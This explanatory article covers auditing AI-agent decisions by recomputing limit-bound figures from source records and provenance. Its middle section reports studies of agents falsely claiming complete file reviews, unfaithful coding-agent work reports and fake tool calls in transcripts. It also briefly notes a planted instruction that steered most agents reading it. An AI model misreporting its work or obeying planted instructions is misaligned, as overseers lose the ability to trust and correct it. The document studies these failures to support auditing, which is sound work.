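# Auditing AI-assisted decisions by tracing provenance and recomputing from source records

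## What an auditor recomputes, and from what

Many decisions depend on a figure that has to stay within a limit. A bank may lend only if an applicant's debt payments stay under a set share of income, and a purchasing department may spend only up to a daily total. When an AI system prepares the decision, it often calculates this figure itself. An auditor can accept the system's figure or recompute it, which means finding the original records behind it and calculating it again without relying on any of the system's totals or summaries.

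The systems at issue here are mainly AI agents. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that works autonomously towards a goal. It runs in a loop, decides its next step, and uses tools, which are external functions such as a web browser or a program that executes code. A tool call is the AI model's request to run one of these functions with specific arguments, and the tool output is the text returned to the model. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use the term "harness" for the ordinary software between the model and its tools. The harness runs the tool calls, formats the results, and condenses the history of the run as it grows.

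Companies also join several agents into a pipeline. One extracts figures from documents, another adds outside data, a third analyses the case, and the last approves it or sends it to a person. Insurers already work this way. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by the insurer AIG that an early rollout made its reviews more than five times faster and raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%. These are AIG's own figures, and even if they are right, a fair number of inputs could still be wrong.

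### The figure and the records behind it

A guarded quantity is a figure that a rule requires to stay within a limit before a decision may go ahead. The term comes from Kurady and colleagues, who use it for cases where every step of a pipeline works correctly but the outcome still breaks the rule. In one of their invented examples, an insurer requires referral to a manager for any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The pipeline reads $210,000 from the first document, compares it with the limit and sends the account down the automatic route. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000, but no step repeats the comparison, and the customer gets a quote that no manager has seen. Kurady and colleagues recommend recomputing guarded quantities from the original evidence, never from the pipeline's own version of it. Their paper is conceptual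 and reports no experiment, so it supports the logic of the method but doesn't show how often such failures happen.

A source record is the earliest stored record of an event or fact, made before the audited pipeline transformed it, such as a payslip, a bank entry or a reading from a laboratory instrument. Medicines research has long had its own definition. In ICH E6(R3), the international guideline for clinical trials, the term covers "original documents or data" along with their metadata and certified copies, according to the glossary reproduced by ACRP, a professional body for trial staff. "Earliest" is relative to the pipeline under audit, so a payslip is a source record for a lender even though it summarizes an employer's payroll entries.

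Summarised state is any total, note, summary or report that a pipeline passes on in place of the source records. It saves time but loses information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how summarising merges many episodes with known sources into one summary with no known source. Even if each summary in a chain is accurate, the last one can be misleading. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance file that starts with five facts relevant to the decision, among them a large past loss marked "under investigation". One step keeps the amount, $180,000, and drops the qualifier. By the time an underwriter reads the file, only one of the five facts is left, and the underwriter approves an account that the full submission would have sent for referral.

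An auditor can trace a summary back to its sources through provenance, the documented origin and history of a piece of data. The web standards body W3C published a general model of provenance, and its *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. From the provenance she learns that the chart came from figures grouped by region, and that the grouping step used a government dataset and a list of regions. The most important part of provenance for recomputation is the lineage record, which lists the inputs and steps that produced an output. OpenLineage, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the dominant open standard, records the job (a named process), the run (one execution of it), and the datasets that the run read and wrote.

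### Event logs, audit trails and lineage

A pipeline can keep extensive documentation and still leave an auditor unable to recompute anything. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. This duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system in use, but the Article does not explicitly require a calculated figure to be linked to the records behind it.

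Lineage describes where data came from, and an audit trail adds who did what and when. In the ICH glossary, which the Global Health Training Centre also publishes, an audit trail covers first entries and later changes to data, "by whom, when and, where applicable, why".

For a loan application, the event log might record a search of the applicant's credit records at 10:42. The audit trail could show which account entered an income of 4,000 euros and that nobody changed it afterwards. Only the lineage would show that the 4,000 came from a single payslip. With just the log and the trail, an auditor would know that the process ran in order, but not which documents to open.

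One file can serve all these purposes. Shah and Kathrotia propose a common record that the harness writes every time information moves, for instance from a tool into the model's working text. It holds the time and step, the responsible person or component, any approval, and identifiers and fingerprints of what went in and what came out. The harness writes it because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Some links are still hard to capture. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents a research assistant that logs each tool call as one line, notes that a command to run an analysis script reveals little about what the script did. The software has to compare the working folder before and after the script runs to find out.

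### A loan that passes on the reported figure

Suppose a lender's rule caps monthly debt payments at 40% of the applicant's average monthly income over the last twelve months. An AI pipeline reads the application and reports a ratio of 36.25%, so the loan passes. An auditor then goes back to the year's pay records and the applicant's debt records.

| | Pipeline's report | Recomputed from source records |
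|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €4,000 (latest payslip) | €42,000 ÷ 12 = €3,500 |
| Monthly debt payments | €900 + €350 + €200 = €1,450 | €900 + €350 + €200 + €150 = €1,600 |
| Debt ratio | 36.25% | 45.7% |
| Result under the 40% cap | Pass | Fail |

The pipeline used a single month's income where the rule requires a twelve-month average, and a fourth debt is missing from the total. Both mistakes lower the ratio. An auditor who repeated the division would confirm that 1,450 divided by 4,000 is 36.25%, which is below 40%, and one who checked the 4,000 against the latest payslip would find that it matches. Neither mistake is visible in the reported figure, but an auditor would find both by applying the wording of the rule to the full set of records.

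### A limit that no single step can see

In the loan case, one step records the wrong value for the quantity the rule applies to, but sometimes no step records that quantity. Kurady and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, but no step records the $270 total, which exceeds the daily limit.

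Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a much larger version in *The Irreversibility Budget*, with fifty purchasing agents that each handle one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 and has its own limit on how often it orders. The company tolerates $250,000 of total exposure per trading day. Exposure is the loss that remains after cancellations and refunds, so a $15,000 order of which the company recovers 75% has an exposure of $3,750. On a calm day, the agents together stay under the company's limit. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying attractive to all of them at once, and each briefly becomes a hundred times more likely to propose an order.

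The checks on individual agents approved every purchase, but the fleet exceeded the shared limit of $250,000 in all 300 runs. Its total spending averaged about $600,000 per run, or 2.4 times the limit. Larger fleets overspent more. Under the same limit, ten agents stayed within it, two hundred reached 9.7 times the limit, and a thousand reached 48 times. An audit of any one agent would find nothing wrong, because only the agents' combined spending exceeded the limit.

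These multiples depend on parameters that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose. The assumption that agents react alike to a shared trigger has some support outside the simulation. In public test runs of AI agents, a single instruction planted in a shared resource led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, even though they were working on different tasks.

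As a remedy, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared ledger that checks each order before the purchase. It charges the order 52% of its value, a cautious estimate of the loss, and rejects any order that would take the total past the limit. This kept every run within the limit as long as the estimates were sound. When the simulated alert also cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, real losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger's balance stayed inside it. The ledger's total is then only a summary, and an auditor who wants the real exposure needs the orders of all fifty agents and the settlement receipts, which the researchers treat as the only reliable evidence of how much money came back. This recomputation can establish an overdraw only after the money has gone.

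### The argument in five premises

The case for trusting a recomputed figure rests on five premises:

1. The rule defines the guarded quantity as a function of source records.
2. Those source records are true and complete.
3. The lineage records correctly identify the source records that the pipeline used.
4. Nobody has altered any of these records since the decision.
5. The recomputation is independent of the pipeline.

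The loan rule can be computed almost entirely from records. It specifies the period and the two amounts to divide, though someone still has to decide whether a bonus counts as income. Other rules require much more judgement. Kurady and colleagues discuss an insurer that escalates any account with three or more "material" exceptions to its guidelines. Their example begins with four candidate exceptions, and successive steps merge, remove or excuse three of them. Whether a discrepancy in floor area is material is a judgement, so two careful auditors could get different counts from the same file.

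Checking whether the records are true and complete requires evidence from outside the pipeline. A payslip can be forged, and a debt to a relative may not appear in any register. ICH, in its guideline's section on data that originate outside a trial, lists accuracy, completeness, provenance and traceability as separate parts of reliability, and an auditor can indeed trace a record that is false. Completeness also depends on grouping the records correctly. If a customer holds accounts under two names, a total for one name will be too low even if the pipeline kept careful logs.

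The lineage premise concerns which records went into the figure, so it can hold even when the pipeline chose the wrong records. In the loan case, a correct lineage record points to one payslip, and an auditor who compares this with the rule about twelve months has already found half the problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, similarly distinguishes influence from support, because a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. If the pipeline deleted the records it set aside, the premise fails permanently. Kurady and colleagues regard the violation as undetectable in that case, since nothing remains from which to work out the true figure.

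The usual safeguard against alteration is a hash chain, a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change to an entry breaks the chain. Shah and Kathrotia rely on one, but they explicitly leave aside an operator who can rewrite the whole store. An auditor often has to consider that case, because the operator may be the company under audit.

Independence is the reason to think that two calculations would not both miss the correct figure in the same way, whereas the other four premises settle whether there is a correct figure to find. A spreadsheet that the auditor builds from the text of the rule is independent in this sense, but a rerun of the pipeline on its recorded inputs is not, because it would use the latest payslip again. A second AI model is not necessarily independent either. Kurady and colleagues warn that two language models that tend to make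 similar judgements may agree on the same mistake. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (2026), a study of entries to a data-analysis competition, adds that candidate answers built on the same prepared evidence inherit any errors in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

If all five premises hold, a match (allowing for rounding) shows that the reported figure is the one the rule defines, and therefore that the comparison with the limit was correct. It does not show whether the limit is sensible, or whether any part of the decision that did not depend on the figure was correct. If one of the premises is false, a match may show only that two calculations agree, as they would if both used the same forged payslip.

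If all five premises hold, a mismatch shows that the reported figure is wrong. Until the auditor has established the premises, a mismatch means only that either the reported figure or a premise is wrong, and the size of the gap does not show which. A wrong figure does not necessarily mean that the lender broke its own rule. If the recomputed ratio had been 38%, the pipeline's 36.25% would have been an error, but the loan would still have been within the cap. The recomputed ratio was 45.7%, so the lender made a loan that its rule forbade.

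## Why an AI system's own account is weak evidence

An auditor who doesn't recompute a figure has to rely on something the pipeline has already written. The evidence for an AI agent's work has four layers, each drawing on the next: the agent's final report, the transcript of the run, the tool outputs stored in that transcript, and the source records that the tools search or read. Information can go missing at each step from the source records to the report.

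| Layer | What it holds | What it can lose from the layer beneath |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent's statement of what it did and found | Files the agent never opened, checks that failed |
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and tool outputs | Outputs stored elsewhere or dropped from the history |
| Tool output | The text a tool returned to the model | Records beyond a search limit or a length limit |
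| Source record | The original document or entry | Nothing within the pipeline, though the record may itself be false |

Several research groups measured these losses in 2026, mostly in software work, where they could check an agent's claims against a log.

### What agents read and what they report

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a test suite called OverclaimBench to compare agents' final reports with their transcripts. It defines an overclaim as a final response that reports work the transcript shows the agent did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or whether the delivered work is correct.

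In each of the suite's five tasks, an agent writes a short brief on a folder of files. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In another, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the last, it turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan. Each folder contains between one and four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while it fails. Every folder fits into the models' context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so a lack of space cannot explain why a file went unread.

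Twelve models attempted each task twenty times. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line software, and four open-weight models, whose parameters are public, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs to judge. Each agent was asked in its prompt to report how it had scoped its review. A program then searched the transcript and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file had reached the model, which is a generous standard. A language model compared each report with the list of touched files and sorted the incomplete reviews by how the agent had described them.

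| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one requested file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. On these tasks, a claim of completeness was weak evidence that the agent had read every file. Agents made 775 such claims, but only 366 runs touched every file, so more than half of these claims were false.

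Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%), probably because they had not read the evidence. Across all runs, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Readers could not tell from a false claim of complete review that evidence had gone unread. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to look. The ratio of 1.8 pools different models and tasks of very different difficulty, so it may not hold beyond these runs.

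Opening every file did not guarantee a sound review. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. When the researchers gave a model one faulty proof on its own, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and rebuilt it from memory.

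In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of a job. Subagents made the reviews more thorough, raising average file coverage from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. But when a review was incomplete, the report was less likely to reveal the gap, and the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

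Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause the behaviour. If graders see only a final response, a report that admits partial coverage may score lower than one that claims to be complete. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI had trained an earlier model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, yet the GPT-5.6 models, released afterwards, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

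The researchers designed the tasks to be long and demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to all agent work.

### Reports from everyday coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use of coding agents. The study drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects, and compared 435 work reports with the records of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. Fifty-seven reports had three or more such claims. The true share could be higher, because the total includes reports with claims that the records could not settle. The rate inside companies could differ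 in either direction, because the developers had all opted into logging and worked in public repositories.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Most of them (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Only 11 claims (3.2%) misreported a quantity, the error closest to a wrong guarded quantity. In one case, an agent added four to-do files to a folder that already held six and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. It corrected the count in the project's status file only after the user asked about the jump. The small share may mean that wrong numbers are rare, or that users seldom notice them, since the collection includes only errors that somebody caught.

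Many false claims appeared alongside real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but for an older version of the software. A reviewer who confirmed only that the check existed would have missed the error.

Reports also leave out most of what an agent does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 SWE-chat sessions with 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A greater concern for an auditor is that when an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. This tendency grew with the size of the departure (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure compares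 only broad types of action, such as reading or writing, so it does not show that the reported outcomes were false.

A sparse report was also a weak predictor of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The share of actions omitted from reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer did so than in other sessions.

The two studies draw on the same collection, so they are not independent samples of users. Smyth and colleagues cite a larger analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent failed its developer. This figure is not the share of all agent reports that were inaccurate. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building other agents from written requirements. Builders that scored 90 or more out of 100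 on the practice cases delivered agents that averaged 9.9 on new ones. Some builders also said they had completed work when their own records contradicted this.

A second AI model can compare a report with its transcript, but the results depend heavily on the method. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of them, and the human coder accepted 36%. Yang and colleagues did better with a detector that looks for specific kinds of error they had catalogued. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught only 60%. Even a perfect detector would check the report only against the transcript, which may itself contain misleading text.

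### A search that found 20 of 4,772 documents

The Pilsudski Institute in New York uses an AI research assistant to search a digitised historical archive of 17,807 documents. When the assistant searched for records from 1920, the tool printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the database held 4,772 matches. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, traced the error to the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. The search fetched at most 20 documents, as its designers intended, but the formatter did not mention this limit in its output. Ninety years each had more matches than one search could return.

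Jeffries found three related defects. A search within a document printed "Searched the FULL text" after reading at most the first million characters. A draft of the same tool showed an estimated page number as an exact one. Documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and the tool output did not state which one a number came from. Nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item, and the assistant once cited the wrong item as a result.

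To measure the effects, Jeffries built 40 cases, ten for each defect, and wrote two versions of every tool output. Both described the same result, but only one stated the missing fact. Three models each answered a question from each version five times, for a total of 1,200 runs. The main results cover 32 of the cases, because Jeffries used the other eight to refine the grading.

| Defect in the tool output | Answers with an unsupported claim, original wording | Same, with clear wording |
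|---|---|---|
| Search limit not stated | 100% | 8% |
| Number of results capped without notice | 62% | 0% |
| Estimate presented as exact | 100% | 20% |
| Numbering system not stated | 100% | 94% |

Clear wording mostly fixed the first three defects but hardly helped with the numbering. The models kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers even when a label identified them correctly. Jeffries concludes that the software itself must validate such identifiers.

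Jeffries then tested whether a second model would catch the errors. For each case, he wrote one false answer and showed it to three verifier models with each version of the tool output. For search limits, capped results and estimates, the verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 verdicts under the original wording and rejected it in all 90 under the clear wording. The answers were identical, so only the tool's text could have changed the verdicts. For the numbering defect, acceptances fell only from 18 to 14 out of 30 verdicts.

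Jeffries then ran a control with 46 false answers that agents had actually written about search limits and capped results. Two verifiers judged each answer under four conditions.

| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A verifier without the missing facts could not detect that the answer was wrong, whichever question it received. A verifier with the facts but the narrower question could still accept a wrong answer because it matched the tool output. The verifiers rejected every false answer only when they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. An auditor therefore has to obtain evidence from outside the tool output and use it to check whether the figure is right, not just whether it agrees with the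 transcript.

These percentages do not measure how often tools mislead agents in practice. Jeffries picked the cases because they contained known defects, and each agent saw a single tool output with no chance to search again. The clear wording also included advice on how to treat the result, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the disclosed fact. However, a coding agent given a short audit prompt found similar defects outside that archive, in OpenClaw and Hermes, two widely used open-source agent systems, and OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a fix.

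### Why a transcript is not a source record

Even a complete, unaltered transcript of the 1920 search would omit the other 4,752 documents. An auditor would see a search, a result of 20 and a matching answer of 20. Only a count in the database reveals the error. The missing debt in the loan example could have been lost in the same way if a search tool had returned only the first three debts.

A signature on the tool output would not help. NabaOS, a system Jeffries discusses, checks an agent's claims against signed receipts for its tool calls, but its developer concedes that a receipt remains valid when the data behind it is wrong.

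A transcript is much better evidence of what the agent did and what text it received. It may well be the earliest available record of whether the agent opened a certain file, and OverclaimBench relies on it for this. But a transcript cannot establish how much an applicant owes, because that fact existed before the run began.

A transcript can be an incomplete record even of the agent's own actions. Some of the command-line programs in OverclaimBench store a subagent's activity separately, so Smyth and colleagues had to merge those records to tell which files the agents had read. Agents can also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

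### Cut results and lost lists

A tool can return an accurate and complete result that the harness then shortens before the model sees it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this loss in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from records of Linux system activity. Over 720 runs, the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. The context window had room for more, since the longest prompt filled only 5.75% of it.

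The harness kept the beginning of each result up to a fixed length and discarded the rest, so whether information reached the model depended on its position in the text. In one group of 742 calls, a list near the beginning reached the model 99.3% of the time, while another list from the same results reached it 4.7% of the time. In a recording from a real deployment, the cut removed all 128 entries of the list that held evidence of the fault.

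This kind of cut affects long lists most. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded results, half of the calls that listed running processes exceeded the limit, compared with 1% of the short summaries. Many guarded quantities are totals over lists, such as payments, debts or earlier claims, so a cut could remove entries that belong in the total.

In a controlled test, though, the lost data did not make the agent's answers worse. The agent identified the faulty process in 14 of 15 runs with complete results and in all 15 with truncated results. It also succeeded in all 15 runs when the researchers reversed the order of the data so that truncation removed the list that identified the faulty process. That process was the busiest on the system and appeared near the top of other tables, so the agent could still find it. However, the median number of tool calls rose from 53 with complete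 results to 68 with truncated results and 76 with the reversed order.

The result was less reassuring when the faulty service did not stand out. On the recording from the real deployment, the agent found the right service in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with cut results. Sehgal and colleagues do not claim that this small test proves the cut caused the difference. A single debt missing from a loan file is probably closer to this case, because the rest of the file may contain no sign of it.

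Sehgal and colleagues could measure the loss because their transcripts stored both the full result and the shortened text. An ordinary log would contain only what reached the model. Two of the seven agent frameworks they surveyed cut tool output by position in much the same way as their software.

Information can also be lost when one agent reports to another. In a separate set of 554 workers, each assigned part of an investigation, 98 passed nothing to the step that wrote the verdict. That step could not distinguish a worker that had found nothing from one that had not reported its findings.

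### Summaries written from other summaries

In context compaction, the harness condenses the history of a long run, and later summaries often build on earlier ones. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) imitated this process with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. It compared a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its full history with eight agents that played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters.

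All six models learned less through the chain of notes than as a single agent with its own history, losing between 19% and 48% of the gain. The length limit alone cannot explain this loss, because the designers had written notes of at most 300 characters that stated all the rules, and models given those notes nearly always did well.

Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of every earlier round, instead of the previous note and one round of play, and changed nothing else. On the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 82% and 70% of the loss for the two strongest models, and 40% for a weaker one. Most of the strong models' loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. Instructions to mark what was verified, or to keep a ledger of confirmed and open points, made little difference.

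The notes did almost no harm in games that a model could work out quickly. In the 13 games that gpt-6.1-sol solved within two rounds, the loss was 0.03 points on a five-point scale. When this model stated a fact correctly in one note, it did so again in the next note 89% of the time. When it stated a fact wrongly, it repeated the error in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time.

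A finished total might therefore survive several handoffs, whether or not it is right. A pattern visible only across many small payments is more likely to be lost, because no single writer sees enough of it to know that it matters. This is an inference from games with invented rules, and Liu does not claim that losses of the same size would occur in real work.

### From file reviews to loans and claims

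None of these experiments involved loan applications or insurance claims, so the rates at which agents misreported their work are a poor guide to those fields. A simple loan file may hold a dozen documents, far fewer than the 240 proofs in OverclaimBench, and a lender can make its software record a value for every required document, so an agent has fewer chances to skip one. A disputed injury claim with years of medical records would be closer to the long reviews in the experiments.

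Errors also come to light sooner in coding than in lending. A developer can run the program again and see that it still fails, which is how many of the false reports in SWE-chat were discovered. A loan that exceeded the lender's cap may be repaid without trouble for years, so nobody has a reason to question the AI system's report on it. A lender therefore cannot treat having few complaints about its AI system's reports as evidence that the reports are accurate.

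The defects in tool output carry over more readily because they depend on the software rather than the subject. A search that returns only 20 results without indicating the limit would hide insurance claims just as it hid archive documents. An auditor can check whether an insurer's tools have such a limit by reading the code or comparing the number of results with a count in the database.

An auditor can also repeat OverclaimBench's basic measurement on a company's own cases. The auditor needs a list of the documents in each file and a transcript that includes any subagents' work, which together show which documents reached the model. If the agents read every document and described their work accurately in a large sample of cases, the auditor would have reason to give that pipeline's reports more weight, at least until the company changed the model or the tools.

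## How lineage records connect a figure to its sources

A list of the documents that reached the model shows an auditor what the pipeline could have used, but not which documents went into the reported figure, or how. Database researchers have studied the link between results and sources for more than twenty years in a simpler setting, where a query in a formal language such as SQL produces a result from tables. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and where-provenance is the place the query copied a value from. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added how-provenance, which describes how the query combined the source records.

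### One query, three kinds of provenance

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains all three with a small travel database. One table lists agencies and another lists their tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and five records matter for the answer.

| Label | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, 415-1200 |
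| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, Santa Cruz, 831-3000 |
| t5 | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| t6 | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |
| t7 | Tours | HarborCruz, Monterey, boat, $200 |

BayTours appears in the result because its agency record, t1, matches two boat tour records, t5 and t6, either of which would be enough. Its why-provenance therefore consists of two sets, {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}. Each set is a "witness", meaning that its records alone would put BayTours in the result. The where-provenance of the number 415-1200 is a single cell, in the phone column of t1.

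Where-provenance works for figures that a pipeline copies unchanged. For the €4,000 that the lender's pipeline took from a payslip, it would lead an auditor to the exact field. It does not help with the €1,450 of monthly debt payments, because the pipeline calculated that figure and no document contains it.

An older approach merges the witnesses into one flat set, {t1, t5, t6}, which Cheney and colleagues call "lineage" and Green and colleagues call "why-provenance". The flat set doesn't show that BayTours requires t1 but only one of the two tours, t5 or t6.

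Provenance also depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two versions of the boat query that always return the same rows, although one copies the agency's name from the agency table and the other from the tour table. An auditor who has only the result cannot tell which version ran, so a lineage record has to include the query.

### Adding and multiplying tags

How-provenance turns the witnesses into a formula. Each source record gets a tag, and the database combines the tags while it runs the query. When the query needs two records together, it multiplies their tags. When it can reach the same row in alternative ways, it adds them. The formula for BayTours is:

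t1·t5 + t1·t6

An auditor can then replace the tags with numbers. If t5 is false, setting it to 0 leaves t1·t6, and BayTours stays in the result. If t1 is false, both terms become 0 and the row disappears. Setting every tag to 1 gives 2, the number of ways the query derives the row.

Tags of this kind form a semiring, a system with addition, multiplication, a 0 and a 1 that follows the rules of school algebra but does not need subtraction. Green and colleagues proved that the usual laws of database queries, such as being able to join tables in any order, hold for tagged records exactly when the tags form a commutative semiring. They also proved that one stored formula is enough to answer many later questions. An auditor can evaluate the same formula with true and false, counts, or degrees of access, so the pipeline's designers do not have to predict what the auditor will ask.

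The formula can distinguish results that a flat set of records cannot. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, two result rows both depend on records r and s, but their formulas are 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. If r proves to be forged, the first row is still supported by 2s², but the second loses both its terms.

### The loan's debts as tagged values

Totals need a further step because removing a source record can change a total's value, whereas in a list it only affects whether a row stays or goes. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) proved that tags on whole rows cannot handle totals and still behave as Green's tags do. One could extend the algebra and store a total for every possible combination of records, but the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added record. Three salaries give seven possible totals, and twenty give more than a million.

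Amsterdamer and colleagues instead attach the tags to the values inside the total. For a department with salaries of 20, 10 and 15, they write p1⊗20 + p2⊗10 + p3⊗15, where the symbol ⊗ pairs each value with the tag of its record. The expression needs only one term per salary. The applicant's monthly debt payments look like this:

d1⊗900 + d2⊗350 + d3⊗200 + d4⊗150

With every tag set to 1, the total is €1,600, the figure the auditor recomputed. Setting d4 to 0 gives €1,450, the figure the pipeline reported. Omitting the one record tagged d4 therefore accounts for the whole difference in the debt total.

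The tags have to count how many times each record appears, not just mark it as present. If the debt register listed the €900 loan twice by mistake, d1 would be 2 and the total would rise to €2,500. Amsterdamer and colleagues show that sums require tags that can hold these counts. A minimum or maximum doesn't require them, because repeating a value leaves the result unchanged.

### From a total to a limit

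A rule on a guarded quantity compares a total with a limit, which SQL expresses in a HAVING clause. Amsterdamer and colleagues could write this comparison as a formula, but it had no truth value until someone assigned values to the tags. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) gives the comparison its own provenance. The paper's general method checks the possible combinations of records and keeps those that satisfy the condition.

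With the correct income of €3,500, the loan's 40% cap allows €1,400 of debt payments. Of the sixteen combinations of the four debts, including the empty one, only two exceed €1,400: all four debts (€1,600) and the first three without the fourth (€1,450). Both contain the first three debts, so if each record is either present or absent, the provenance of the breach is d1·d2·d3.

The breach therefore depends on all of the first three debts. If any one of them proved false, the payments would fall to €1,400 or less and the loan would be within the cap. The fourth debt does not affect the outcome, although leaving it out was an error. An auditor with little time should confirm the first three debts and the income before checking the fourth.

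Of the pipeline's two mistakes, the wrong income figure was enough on its own to turn a fail into a pass. With an income of €4,000, the cap would be €1,600. The four debts total exactly €1,600, which does not exceed the cap, so the loan would have passed even if the pipeline had included the fourth debt.

Going through every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of records grows. Sen and colleagues offer faster methods for counts, sums, minimums and maximums, but these are fast only in certain cases. They built the methods into ProvSQL, a system that adds provenance tracking to an ordinary database, and judged its performance viable on a real dataset. GProM is another such system. Both usually rewrite a query so that its results carry their tags.

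### Tables or individual records

Lineage tools can record sources at different levels of detail. For the loan, a basic OpenLineage record might show only that the run read the debt register and the payslip table and wrote a debt ratio. The record would be the same whether the run added up three debts or four.

Table-level lineage gives the whole debt register a single tag, set to 1 or 0. The applicant's total can then only be €1,600 or €0, and neither matches the pipeline's €1,450. Record-level lineage tags each debt separately, so it can represent a run that used only three of them.

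Table-level lineage is still enough to establish that €1,450 is wrong. An auditor who knows which table and version the pipeline read can select the applicant's debts and calculate a total of €1,600. With only four debts, the auditor could also guess from the €150 gap which one was missing. In an account with hundreds of payments, many sets of missing records could add up to the same gap, and only record-level lineage would identify the right one.

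### A common model for documents, programs and people

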